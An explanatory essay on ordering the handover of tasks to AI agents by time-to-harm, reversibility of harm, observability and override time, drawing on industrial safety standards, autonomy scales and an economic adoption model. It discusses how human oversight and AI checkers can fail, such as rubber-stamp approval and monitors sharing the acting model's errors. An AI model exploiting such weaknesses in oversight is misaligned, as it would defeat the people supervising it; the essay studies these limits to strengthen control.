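# The Order in Which Sectors Hand Control to AI, Judged by Reversibility of Harm

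## What handing control to an AI means, and why order matters

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending messages, changing files or operating equipment. An agent that books a meeting for the wrong day causes a nuisance that an apology and a new invitation can fix. An agent that fires a missile at the wrong aircraft kills people, perhaps before anyone notices the mistake. The two agents may have the same freedom to act and err equally often, but their errors have different consequences, which is the basis for the proposed order. Sectors should let AI act on its own first in tasks where errors do harm slowly, are noticeable, and can be stopped and undone, and last in tasks where they cannot.

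Even scheduling a meeting can be trivial in one setting and serious in another. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists appointments on the wrong date among typical agent errors and notes that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health.

### Handover, prior approval and supervised autonomy

Handover means giving an AI system authority to act in a task without a person approving each action first. Under prior approval, the system proposes an action and a person must agree before it happens. Under supervised autonomy, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. Supervised autonomy is already a form of handover, because the supervisor no longer approves each action. People often call both arrangements "human oversight", which hides the difference. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework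 for AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) holds that most disputes about oversight are really about which of the two is meant.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives a finer scale of five levels, each defined by the role that remains for the user. It illustrates every level with the same user request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

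| Level and user's role | What happens with the request | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on demand | Everything; the agent takes no action without the user's say |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent agree on a plan and divide the work | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Pause the agent and request changes, though perhaps not take over |
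| 4. Approver | The agent works alone and returns only when it gets stuck or needs a sign-off | Accept or refuse the actions that need approval |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything, including the final report | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

The name of level 4, "approver", can mislead. The user approves only a few actions, some of which they may have listed in advance, and hands over all the rest. Users approve every action beforehand only near the bottom of the scale. At the top, they supervise only through a log and an off switch.

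Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, and can let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. Any proposal about the order in which sectors hand over control depends on this claim. If autonomy simply followed from capability, each sector would switch over when the models became good enough, and there would be no order to choose. Limiting an agent's autonomy remains possible even if competition makes it expensive.

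However, the scale covers only who may intervene, not whether they can do so in time. A level 5 agent that books meetings and a level 5 agent that launches interceptors both have an off-switch. The switch is ample protection when the agent is booking meetings, but when it is launching interceptors, the switch may be useless by the time someone reaches it.

One reason not to require prior approval everywhere is that it becomes less effective over time. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4, since a user who has stopped paying attention will approve things without reading them. Ghanem goes further and argues that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than letting the system run within tight limits and auditing a sample afterwards. Ghanem bases this on studies of human complacency and did not measure the two arrangements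 side by side. But if this is even roughly right, a sector that has people review harmless actions will leave them less attention for dangerous ones.

Users have already started to move up the scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use its AI model Claude, including the programming agent Claude Code. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users relied less on prior approval and more on supervising the agent as it worked, interrupting it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

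In a separate sample of 998,481 actions by agents that outside customers had built on Claude, software engineering made up nearly half. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures need care because Claude itself did the classifying, the data come from one company and from late 2025 and early 2026, and jobs with many small steps, such as editing code, weigh heavily in the sample. An email to a customer also counts as irreversible, so the 0.8% does not measure how serious the harm would be. Still, handover seems to have begun in a field where most errors are easy to undo. This was not planned, but happened because software engineers were the first to build such tools and use them at scale. Anthropic expects agents to spread into fields with higher stakes, and the accident of which field came first is no guide to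 how handover should proceed there.

### The four criteria

The sequencing proposal ranks tasks by four properties. Time-to-harm is the time from a wrong action to the first damage that nobody can then prevent. Reversibility of harm is how much of the damage people can undo, how soon and at what cost. Observability is whether, and how soon, someone able to act on a failure would notice it. Override time runs from when someone notices the failure to when the system has stopped or reached a safe state, including the time that person needs to decide.

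The wrongly booked meeting does well on all four criteria, provided that someone checks the calendar before the day. The missile does badly on most of them, and its observability is worse than it looks, because the crew can easily see the launch but may go on believing that the target was hostile. A case can also do well on one criterion and badly on another. A wrong entry in a benefits database is easy to correct, but it may go unnoticed for years, and nobody will reverse the harm until someone knows about it.

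### Where the proposal comes from

This proposal combines ideas from safety engineering, the economics of irreversible choices and recent guidance on AI agents. No founding text sets it out, and the ideas were not developed to be used together.

Safety engineers judge a system by the consequences of its failures as well as by its average performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control, and reports that every safety-critical field ties reliability to consequences and sets target probabilities for catastrophic failures. It adds that greater capability does not automatically make a system more reliable. A better test score is therefore not enough reason to hand control of a sector to AI sooner.

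In economics, delaying a choice has value in itself when the choice is hard to reverse and more information is coming. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models several sectors adopting a new technology while society learns about its risks, and finds that adoption should be gradual. In the published version's model, a rule that treats every sector alike helps but generally falls short of the best outcome.

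The guidance on agents is newer and more practical. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes matching human oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action, and relaxing it as an agent proves reliable. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), with international partners, tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks.

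Two research papers come closer to the proposal, though both concern single actions or tasks rather than sectors. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, names reversibility as one of the traits that should decide how much authority to delegate. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it, executing a financial trade or deleting a database is not. Ghanem proposes five criteria for how far to automate an action in software security: the severity of the consequences, reversibility, time pressure, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can shape the inputs. Ghanem gives reversibility the most weight because it "converts an error into a cost". An agent may therefore block a suspicious source of traffic by itself if the block expires automatically, but it needs a person's approval to merge code that handles logins.

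Ghanem's scheme also makes it difficult to rank whole sectors. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether "the tester" should be autonomous, because testing includes both harmless actions in an isolated copy and dangerous ones on live systems. Similarly, a hospital sends appointment reminders and also sets the dose on an infusion pump. The objection is a good one, so the order has to rank tasks first, and "finance" or "medicine" can only be shorthand for the tasks that carry the main risk there. Sectors are still useful units because licences, shared networks and the supply of people able to take the work back all exist above the level of a single action.

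The other difficulty is speed, because human slowness can be used to argue both against autonomy and for it. A short time-to-harm seems a reason to hold back, since nobody can step in. But Ghanem counts a short decision window in favour of autonomy, because where a person cannot review in time, the only options are to let the machine act within limits or not to automate at all. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person define in advance which actions the machine may take at full speed, and include only those the organisation can reverse in a time it can tolerate. That works for a traffic block with an expiry date, but it helps little with missile defence, where the action that has to be fast is also irreversible.

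### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about what people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, just as it would be logical to drive less once self-driving cars proved safer. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he also said the reporting blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

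Handover, as defined above, always means handing over the second of these, authority over a task. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for a much larger matter, the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. One can reject that belief entirely and still have to decide whether an AI may renew a prescription. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, insists on human control but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

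The self-driving comparison is a strong argument, but it only compares how often machines and people crash on average. The four criteria concern cases where the machine is wrong. A system that errs less often than a person may still be a poor candidate for early handover if nobody can catch or repair its errors.

### Why older automation counts as evidence

Present AI agents have a short record, mostly in software, but older machines have acted without prior approval for decades in the sectors that matter most here. Trading programs place orders automatically, protective relays disconnect power lines when they sense a fault, and missile-defence systems can select and engage targets in automatic modes. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy said that people had in many ways already surrendered control because they are too slow for such processes.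 He put the share of stock trades made by machines at over 85%.

These old accidents are fair evidence about time-to-harm, reversibility and override time, because much of what they teach does not depend on how the machine reached its decision. If a relay wrongly opens a power line, the same customers lose electricity just as fast as if an AI had opened it, and control room staff have the same telephones and switches. Time-to-harm and reversibility depend largely on the task, and override time depends in good part on the organisation around it.

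Older automated systems are weaker evidence about how often an AI system fails, and in what way. Engineers wrote the older systems' rules by hand, so after an accident an investigator can usually find the setting or line of code responsible. A current AI model gets its behaviour from training, and there may be no such line. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that the classic safety methods for hardware rely on parts with known functions and measured failure rates. Those methods already fit ordinary software badly, because its failures are systematic rather than random, and they fit trained models worse. It is an open question whether an agent will give the same result when it runs the same task twice. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a pattern in which most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, so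 a long run of small errors may be poor evidence of how severe the worst failure could be.

The difference between AI and traditional systems is easy to overstate. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which takes lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, notes that seemingly magical misbehaviour also occurred in traditional hardware and software. Hand-written rules can have effects that the people who wrote them did not expect, especially when several systems interact.

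Present AI can also take a wider range of actions than earlier machines. A relay can only open or close a circuit, while an agent with the use of a computer can, as IMDA observes, do anything that a person can do with a computer and a browser. When a machine behaves flexibly, the psychologist Joshua Greene asked Conn, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" The older cases probably understate this risk in present AI, because their failures stayed within a short list of possible actions.

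Comparisons with older machines may also be too harsh on AI, because a relay cannot signal uncertainty and an AI agent sometimes can. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. The company warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. When it does, a person sees the doubtful case before any harm begins, which few older machines made possible.

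## Four criteria and how to measure them

A person usually has time to think when an agent stops to ask a question, but has only as much time as the task allows to respond when the agent acts and gets it wrong. Two people will disagree about how much time that is unless they measure it between the same two moments. Engineers in chemical plants, the car industry and nuclear power had to settle such points long before AI agents existed. Their standards supply most of what the criteria need, but less for reversibility.

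### Time-to-harm

Time-to-harm comes from process safety time, a term in IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic protection in chemical plants, refineries and similar works. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) explains that this is the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the protective function does not act. It is a property of the process only, so better alarms do not lengthen it. Neither would a more capable AI in the control room, though it might make fewer mistakes.

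Engineers could still arrive at different figures, because damage often becomes unavoidable some time before it happens. Suppose a wrong command would burst a vessel after 30 minutes, and the pressure keeps rising for 5 minutes after someone cuts the heat. Under IEC 61511, the period ends at the burst, and engineers have to allow for the lag separately. Under IEC 61508, the more general standard behind it, the period ends when the preventive action has to be complete, according to the definition that Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes. Time-to-harm likewise runs from the wrong action to the last moment when stopping the system would still prevent the first damage, which here is 25 minutes. Adding the 5-minute lag to the override time would then count it twice.

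The measured time also depends on which damage counts. Primatech notes that engineers have no unique way to define a hazardous event, and AI tasks have the same problem. If an agent wrongly rejects a mortgage application, the harm might be the rejection itself or the loss of the house three weeks later. Whoever measures has to name the damage first and, if a task can do several kinds, time each of them. They should also use the shortest credible time rather than the average. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, adds that the protection should be quick enough under worst-case conditions.

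### Observability and detection delay

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part of a product can fail. Traditionally, they score each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. A high detection score means the existing checks will probably not catch the fault before the product reaches the customer.

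Observability derives from the detection score, but the score is a poor measure for this purpose. It doesn't account for time, and multiplying it by severity and frequency can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same result. A disaster with a severity of 10, a frequency of 1 and a detection score of 6 comes to 60, as does a nuisance with scores of 2, 10 and 3.

Detection delay is measured in time rather than as a score. It runs from the wrong action until a person or an independent device notices it and is in a position to respond. An entry in a log that nobody reads does not count as detection, nor does a complaint to a call centre whose staff cannot reach the people running the system. An organisation can measure the delay by planting known errors and timing how long each goes undetected. It should report the share never found alongside the delay for the rest. If staff catch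 nine planted errors in about ten minutes each and never find the tenth, reporting only "ten minutes on average" is misleading.

Planted errors can also make a check look better than it is, especially when the checker is another AI model. Ghanem, whose criteria include an independent check, proposes measuring that independence by dividing the checker's miss rate on the acting model's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted from elsewhere. A checker that misses 20% of the acting model's errors but only 5% of planted ones has a ratio of 4, so testing it on planted errors alone would understate its miss rate fourfold. Researchers have measured shared errors between pairs of models, but, as Ghanem acknowledges, it is still a hypothesis that models that write, defend and test the same software all fail together.

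### Override time

Pressing the stop button is usually a small part of override time. The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), by the safety engineer John McDermid, argues that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill. The knowledge has to come from outside the system. A judge who receives a recommended prison sentence from a system can consult case law, but an operator whose only information comes from the system may end up clicking "OK" every time.

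Stopping safely can be slow too. A self-driving car on a motorway may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, and a ship may need several days to reach port. McDermid calls the end point a minimum risk state, and override time runs until the system reaches it. The task still has to be done in the meantime, and it matters a good deal whether the fallback is a person, a simpler device or nothing.

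The car industry calls the same ability "controllability". Under ISO 26262, its standard for failures in vehicle electronics, engineers estimate how likely the driver or other people nearby are to avoid a particular harm by reacting in time. The grades run from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. Engineers combine the grade with the severity of the harm and how often the car is in the relevant situation to determine how strict the safety requirements should be.

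An optimistic guess about the driver can therefore offset a high severity grade. For example, adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but on a tightly curved exit ramp its radar may lose that car, and the system may fail to slow down. The resulting collision can get the highest severity grade, but exit ramps are a small part of driving and the driver is supposed to brake, so this situation alone may lead to no special safety requirement. The final grade depends on the worst situation the engineers consider, so another one may still raise it. Only tests with people can show whether drivers who have grown used to the system brake in time, but engineers usually have to assign the grade before there is a finished design to test.

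Nuclear regulators presume the opposite. *Early initiation of safety systems*, a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, uses the design assumption that a plant should be able to protect itself without its operators for the first 30 minutes after a fault. A designer who wants to rely on people sooner has to justify it.

The American rules developed out of a worry about relying on operators. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-17*, plants in 1978 depended on operators to respond to certain disturbances. In some reactors, staff had to switch the emergency cooling from one mode to another by hand after a pipe broke, and the size of the break determined how long they had. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) introduced time tests. The designer could count on an operator action in the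 safety analysis if it passed; otherwise the plant needed automatic protection or a different design. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes these tests as simple rules for early design work, with conservative margins and built-in delays. The present edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how a plant should calculate, validate and keep track of the times.

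The burden of proof for reactor operators also applies to people who supervise AI agents. A supervisor should count as a safeguard only after someone has timed them doing the job, preferably in a surprise drill. The 30-minute figure does not apply, because diagnosing a reactor fault is far harder than pausing a program that sends emails.

### Three things called reversible

People use "reversible" to describe the action, the harm and the handover, and a task can be reversible in one of these senses but not in another.

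Whether an action is reversible depends on what the tool does and how hard the change is to roll back in practice. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, stress that it does not depend on who authorised the action. A manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recall. Their scale separates changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, pending records and editable fields, from those that are hard to undo, such as payments, final submissions and updates to official records. Designers have some choice over reversibility, since an agent that writes a pending case note, which a caseworker can amend, does much of the same work as one that submits the finished filing.

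Reversing an action may not reverse the harm. Suppose an agent sends a tenant's money to the wrong account on Monday, the rent falls due on Wednesday, and the bank recalls the payment on Friday. The money is back, but the rent was late, and if the landlord has already let the flat to someone else, recalling the payment won't get the flat back for the tenant. Harm can also be repaired when the action can't be undone. Nobody can unsend an email with the wrong meeting date, but a second email can correct the mistake.

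The proposed order depends on how reversible the harm is, so the criteria should measure the position of the person harmed, not the state of the computer system. They should cover how much of the loss that person gets back, how soon, and who pays. "Customers recover 95% of the money within two days, but bear any late fees themselves" comes much closer to this than "The bank can recall payments", and a second person could check it.

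Safety standards only partly account for reversibility. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, has four severity categories. Significant environmental damage is "catastrophic" if it is irreversible and "critical" if it is reversible. For financial loss, the category depends only on the amount, so a loss of $10 million or more is catastrophic whether or not it is recoverable.

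Reversibility of the handover is a property of the sector. A bank might be able to recall every payment its AI agent makes but have no staff left who could process payments by hand. A hospital might have enough trained staff to stop using an AI dosing tool tomorrow, but that would not help a patient the tool overdosed last week. Reversibility of the handover also changes over the years, for instance as people lose manual skills, while the reversibility of a particular harm is mostly fixed by the task. A high score on one kind of reversibility cannot make up for a low score on the other.

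### The time margin

Three of the criteria are times, so they fit into one formula:

**Time margin = time-to-harm − detection delay − override time**

A supervisor can prevent the first harm if the result is positive, but not if it is negative, however attentive they are. Two invented tasks show the difference. In the first, an agent wrongly switches off the cooling in a cold store, and the first food spoils after two hours. In the second, an agent adds too much of a chemical at a waterworks, and the water passes the last valve before people's homes after two minutes.

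| | Cold store | Waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-harm | 120 minutes | 120 seconds |
| Detection delay | 15 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Override time | 15 minutes | 150 seconds |
| Time margin | 90 minutes | −45 seconds |

The waterworks detects its error sixty times faster and still fails. Better sensors would not be enough, because even with instant detection the margin would be −30 seconds. The operator takes longer to understand the alarm, decide and close the valve than the water takes to get there. An independent device that closed the valve in 5 seconds would change the margin to 100 seconds. The device would then be the safeguard, and the operator's job would be to check that it works.

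The cold store's comfortable margin depends on someone being on site. If the nearest engineer needs 150 minutes to arrive on a Sunday night, the margin falls to −45 minutes. A weekly average would hide this, so the figure to report is the margin for the worst credible shift.

Plant engineers already do a similar subtraction. PTQ (2025), a refining industry trade magazine, divides process safety time into the time until a reading reaches the level that triggers the protection and the time left for the protection to work. Engineers choose the trigger level. Setting it closer to normal operation leaves more time to respond but usually causes more false alarms, and people who hear many false alarms may take longer to believe a real one.

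The margin is less useful when damage starts at once and builds up gradually. Suppose that an agent begins paying out wrong refunds at a rate of $200 a minute. The time-to-harm is practically zero, so the margin is negative under any supervisor, but an hour of this may be quite tolerable. A second formula fits such cases better:

**Damage before the stop = rate of damage × (detection delay + override time)**

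With a detection delay of 45 minutes and an override time of 15, the company pays out $12,000 before the agent stops. Detecting the error after 15 minutes or limiting the agent's payments to $100 a minute would halve that amount. The limit is often easier to guarantee because it does not require anyone to be awake. If the company later recovers 90% of the money, the lasting loss is $1,200 plus the cost of recovering the rest.

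The formula assumes a constant rate of damage. When an error spreads, as when other systems copy a wrong record, the rate grows and the formula underestimates the damage. One then has to add up the damage minute by minute, and the damage per minute is highest just before the stop.

### Software that leaves no time to intervene

*MIL-STD-882E* sorts military software by nearly the same test as the time margin. Its five software control categories describe how much authority a program has over hardware that could hurt someone, and whether anything else can intervene. A lower category number means more autonomy, and more autonomous software requires more work to show that it is reliable (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022, *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*).

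| Category | What the software does | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no possibility of safe detection and intervention before an accident | Handover with a negative time margin |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Supervised autonomy with a positive time margin |
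| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups for each hazard | Prior approval, plus backups |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | Advice |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no authority over safety-related hardware and supplies no safety-related information | No equivalent needed |

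The standard sorts software this way because it considers the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine, and it does not accept historical data as a basis for estimating it. Assessors therefore combine the severity of the possible harm with the software's degree of control. The four criteria leave out error rates for much the same reason, which applies more strongly to an AI model whose behaviour changes with each new version.

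An AI that only gives advice can still be dangerous. If an operator has to act immediately on what a screen shows, the standard puts the display in Category 2, along with software that controls the machinery. The operator has no time to question the display, so a wrong or missing message leads to an accident almost as directly as a wrong command.

The same entry shows why it helps to put the test into numbers. Its assumption for such displays is that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for the operator to respond. Read literally, this means the operator will be too late or at best just in time, which is presumably the opposite of what was meant. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the current edition of the standard, which dates from 2012.

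### When harm comes too fast for people

When the time-to-harm is too short for a supervisor to stop the machine, people are often too slow to do the job themselves, which is one of the main reasons to automate it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, accept both arguments. They distinguish four functions that a machine can take over, each to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. They are wary of highly automating decisions when a wrong one would have serious consequences, but make an exception for emergencies in which a person has no time to respond. Their example is a nuclear reactor that automatically inserts its control rods to shut down when it detects a serious fault.

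Any comparison between people and machines should also account for the time limit. *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation* (Parasuraman and Byrne, 2002) contrasts two analyses. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) considered only how accurate each side's decisions were. Inagaki (1999) took account of the time available after an abnormal event, such as an engine failure just before the speed at which a pilot can no longer safely abandon take-off. In that case, a correct decision that comes two seconds late may put the aircraft off the end of the runway.

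Much of the conflict goes away when two periods are measured separately. The argument for automation concerns the time between an outside event, such as the engine failure, and the harm that follows if nobody acts. Time-to-harm is measured from the machine's own wrong action. In the reactor, the outside event leaves very little time to act. Nobody can prevent a mistaken shutdown either, but this hardly matters because the operator loses some days of electricity sales and then starts the reactor again. A protection system may therefore be worth having even if it shuts the plant down ten times without cause for every real emergency, whereas a weapon that fired at harmless aircraft at the same rate would not be.

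A short window is therefore a good argument for letting a machine act, but only if people can tolerate its false alarms. If the wrong action is also fast and irreversible, speed strengthens the case against letting the machine act as well as the case for it, so speed alone can't be used to decide between them.

Ghanem's five criteria for software security run into the same difficulty when Ghanem combines them into a rule. Time pressure, which the rule calls time-criticality, is the decision window divided by the time a competent person needs for a review. With a window of one minute and a review that takes five, the ratio is 0.2, and approving each action is out of the question. (Confusingly, the rule calls time-criticality "high" when this ratio is low.) The criteria then set an upper limit on autonomy:

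- **Full autonomy** requires a fast automatic undo, minor consequences, a strong independent check and little exposure to attackers.
- **Action within limits set in advance** is allowed if the window is too short for review and the action is either reversible or easy to check independently. It is also allowed if the action misses only one of the conditions for full autonomy.
- **Prior approval** applies if the consequences are serious or the action is hard to undo, and there is enough time for an informed review.
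- **Advice only** applies if no good independent check exists and either the consequences are serious or attackers can shape the inputs.

The rule works well for blocking a suspicious source of traffic, since the window is short and the block expires. When an action is serious, irreversible, hard to check and too fast for review, the rule allows the machine only to give advice. Nobody has time to read that advice, so in practice neither the machine nor a person acts. That may be the right outcome, but it has a downside, because the outside threat continues in the meantime.

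The word "or" in the rule for action within limits causes a further problem. Taken literally, it lets a machine take an irreversible action at full speed if a strong independent check exists. Elsewhere, though, Ghanem makes reversibility the defining property of anything a machine may do within such limits, which favours the stricter reading that the action must be reversible. For an action that kills when it is wrong, the choice between the two readings decides whether the machine may act at all. Ghanem also lets each organisation decide what counts as "low" and "high", so two organisations could grade the same action differently. Measuring time in minutes and losses in money leaves less room for such differences.

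A negative margin can sometimes be fixed. An agent can stage its action as a draft, or the organisation can build in a delay if the outside event allows one. An automatic off switch can also replace the supervisor, as when computerised stock markets suspend trading in a share whose price leaves a set range. If none of this works, according to the University of York article, humans exercise control when they decide whether to deploy the system, and they need enough evidence beforehand that it will shut itself down or reach a safe state when necessary. McDermid adds that this evidence is more complicated to produce for a system that uses machine learning and can adapt while running.

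## Why sectors that are hard to switch back should wait

People who decide whether to deploy a system also decide when, and waiting can be the better choice even when deployment looks worthwhile today.

### The value of waiting

Economists first worked out this argument for wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people can develop now or later. Development is permanent, nobody knows exactly what the untouched land is worth, and people will learn more about its value over time. Someone who accounts for this future learning should be more reluctant to develop the land than someone who ignores it.

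Suppose a government is deciding whether to dam a valley. There is a 70% chance that the valley is ordinary, in which case the dam would bring a net gain of $60 million, and a 30% chance that it contains something precious, in which case the dam would bring a net loss of $100 million. On average, building now is worth $12 million. If the government instead waits a year for a survey that will settle the question, the delay reduces the gain to $50 million, but the government will build only if the valley is ordinary. Waiting is therefore worth 70% of $50 million, or $35 million, which is $23 million more than building now.

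The OECD defines the "quasi-option value" of a delay as the value of the information that people gain by putting off an irreversible commitment. Here that value is $30 million, the expected loss that the survey prevents, while the delay costs $7 million on average. The government doesn't have to be risk-averse to prefer waiting, since it only compares averages. But it would have no reason to wait if it could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, or if nobody was going to do the survey.

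### A model with many sectors

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, using a model of gradual adoption. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, sectors that use the new technology will want to go back, but some won't be able to. For example, they suggest that schools may be unable to give up AI language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

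Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year, so each quiet year is weak evidence that none is coming. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the estimated chance of an eventual disaster falls from 20% at the start to 13% after ten quiet years, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty.

Before any disaster, a sector should switch to the new technology once

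**aN − O > p × h × k × [ O/(r − g) + (m − a)N/(r − f) ]**

The letters differ from those in the paper, where some symbols have other meanings than in the models below.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's chart |
|---|---|---|
| O, N | Yearly output of a sector with the old technology, and with the new one before adjusting for how well it suits the sector | Equal at the start |
| a | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
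| p | Current belief that a disaster will ever come | 20% at the start |
| h | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if it is coming | 5% |
| k | Chance that the sector cannot switch back | 50% |
| m | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
| r | Discount rate, by which future output counts for less | 4% |
| g, f | Yearly growth of the old and the new technology | 2%, and either 2.6% or 3.8% |

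The left-hand side is the extra output the sector gains this year from using the new technology. The right-hand side is the expected loss from using it this year. The product of the first two factors, p and h, is the chance that the disaster strikes this year, and k is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The term in square brackets is the loss from being stuck for good, which is the forgone output of the old technology plus the damage in excess of what the new technology produces. Dividing by the discount rate minus the growth rate converts a yearly amount that grows forever into its value today. For the old technology, that value is 1 divided by 0.02, or 50 years' worth of output.

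k measures how hard it is to reverse the handover, not the harm, so a sector with a low k can probably switch back.

In the paper's chart, every sector has the same 50% chance of getting stuck, and only the damages differ. The condition also works when the chance differs between sectors. Keeping the chart's other values, four sectors would adopt in these years:

| Damage as a multiple of output | Chance of getting stuck | Adoption if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Adoption if it grows 3.8% a year |
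|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | Year 16 | Year 24 |
| 5 | 10% | Year 22 | Year 34 |
| 2 | 90% | Year 36 | Year 46 |
| 3 | 90% | Year 43 | Year 57 |

In the first sector, at the lower growth rate, the new technology produces about 10% more than the old one a little after year 16. By then the estimated chance of an eventual disaster has fallen to 9.9%, which makes the chance of one in the current year about 0.5%. The chance that a disaster happens that year and the sector gets stuck is a tenth of that, 0.05%. A stuck sector would lose about 208 years of the old technology's output, so the expected loss is about 10% of a year's output. This equals the gain, so the sector switches.

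In the same year, a sector with the same damages and a 90% chance of getting stuck faces an expected loss of about 93% of a year's output for the same 10% gain. It has to wait until around year 43, when the new technology is 30% better and the believed probability of a disaster has fallen to 2.8%.

The second and third rows matter most for the order. The sector whose damages would be five times its output hands control to AI fourteen years before the one whose damages would be only twice its output, because the first is much more likely to be able to switch back. Ranking sectors only by how large the damages could be would reverse the order of these two.

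Over long periods, faster improvement in the new technology makes every sector wait longer to adopt it, but only if the damages are larger than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damages grow with the technology's abilities, so a sector stuck with a fast-improving technology faces fast-growing damage. Faster growth also gives the distant future more weight, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. Where the damages are smaller, faster growth leads to earlier adoption.

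The order of the four sectors is more reliable than the years, and it is the same at both growth rates. The years are not forecasts, because they depend on assumptions such as the 20% starting belief. That figure doubles the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser misuse.

The model also leaves out harm that remains after a sector switches back. It assumes that harm starts with the disaster and stops as soon as the sector gives up the technology, so a sector that can switch back suffers no damage. If k is zero, the condition implies that a sector should adopt as soon as the new technology is better. A missile-defence unit with a trained crew ready to take over has a low k, so the model would place it among the first to adopt, although returning control to the crew can't undo the deaths if the unit shoots down an aircraft by mistake.

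One can add this kind of harm to the model as a lasting loss. It is part of the expected loss but is not multiplied by k, because it remains even if the sector switches back. Shortly after year 16 in the example, a sector that could certainly switch back should still wait if the disaster would do lasting harm worth more than about 21 years of its old output. Difficulty in reversing the handover and difficulty in reversing the harm are therefore separate reasons to wait, and the published model covers only the first.

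### Why firms may go in the opposite order

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a firm applies the same condition for adopting a technology as society would, but counts only the damage it bears itself, not the damage it causes others. It therefore adopts too early, and how much too early varies between sectors. Their example is AI-made disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms.

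Suppose two sectors each have a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. In the first, damages would be five times output, but firms would bear only 1.5 times output. In the second, damages would be twice output, and firms would bear all of them. With the lower growth rate, society would want the second sector to adopt AI in about year 29 and the first in year 43. Left to themselves, firms in the first sector would adopt it in year 24, five years before firms in the second and 19 years too soon.

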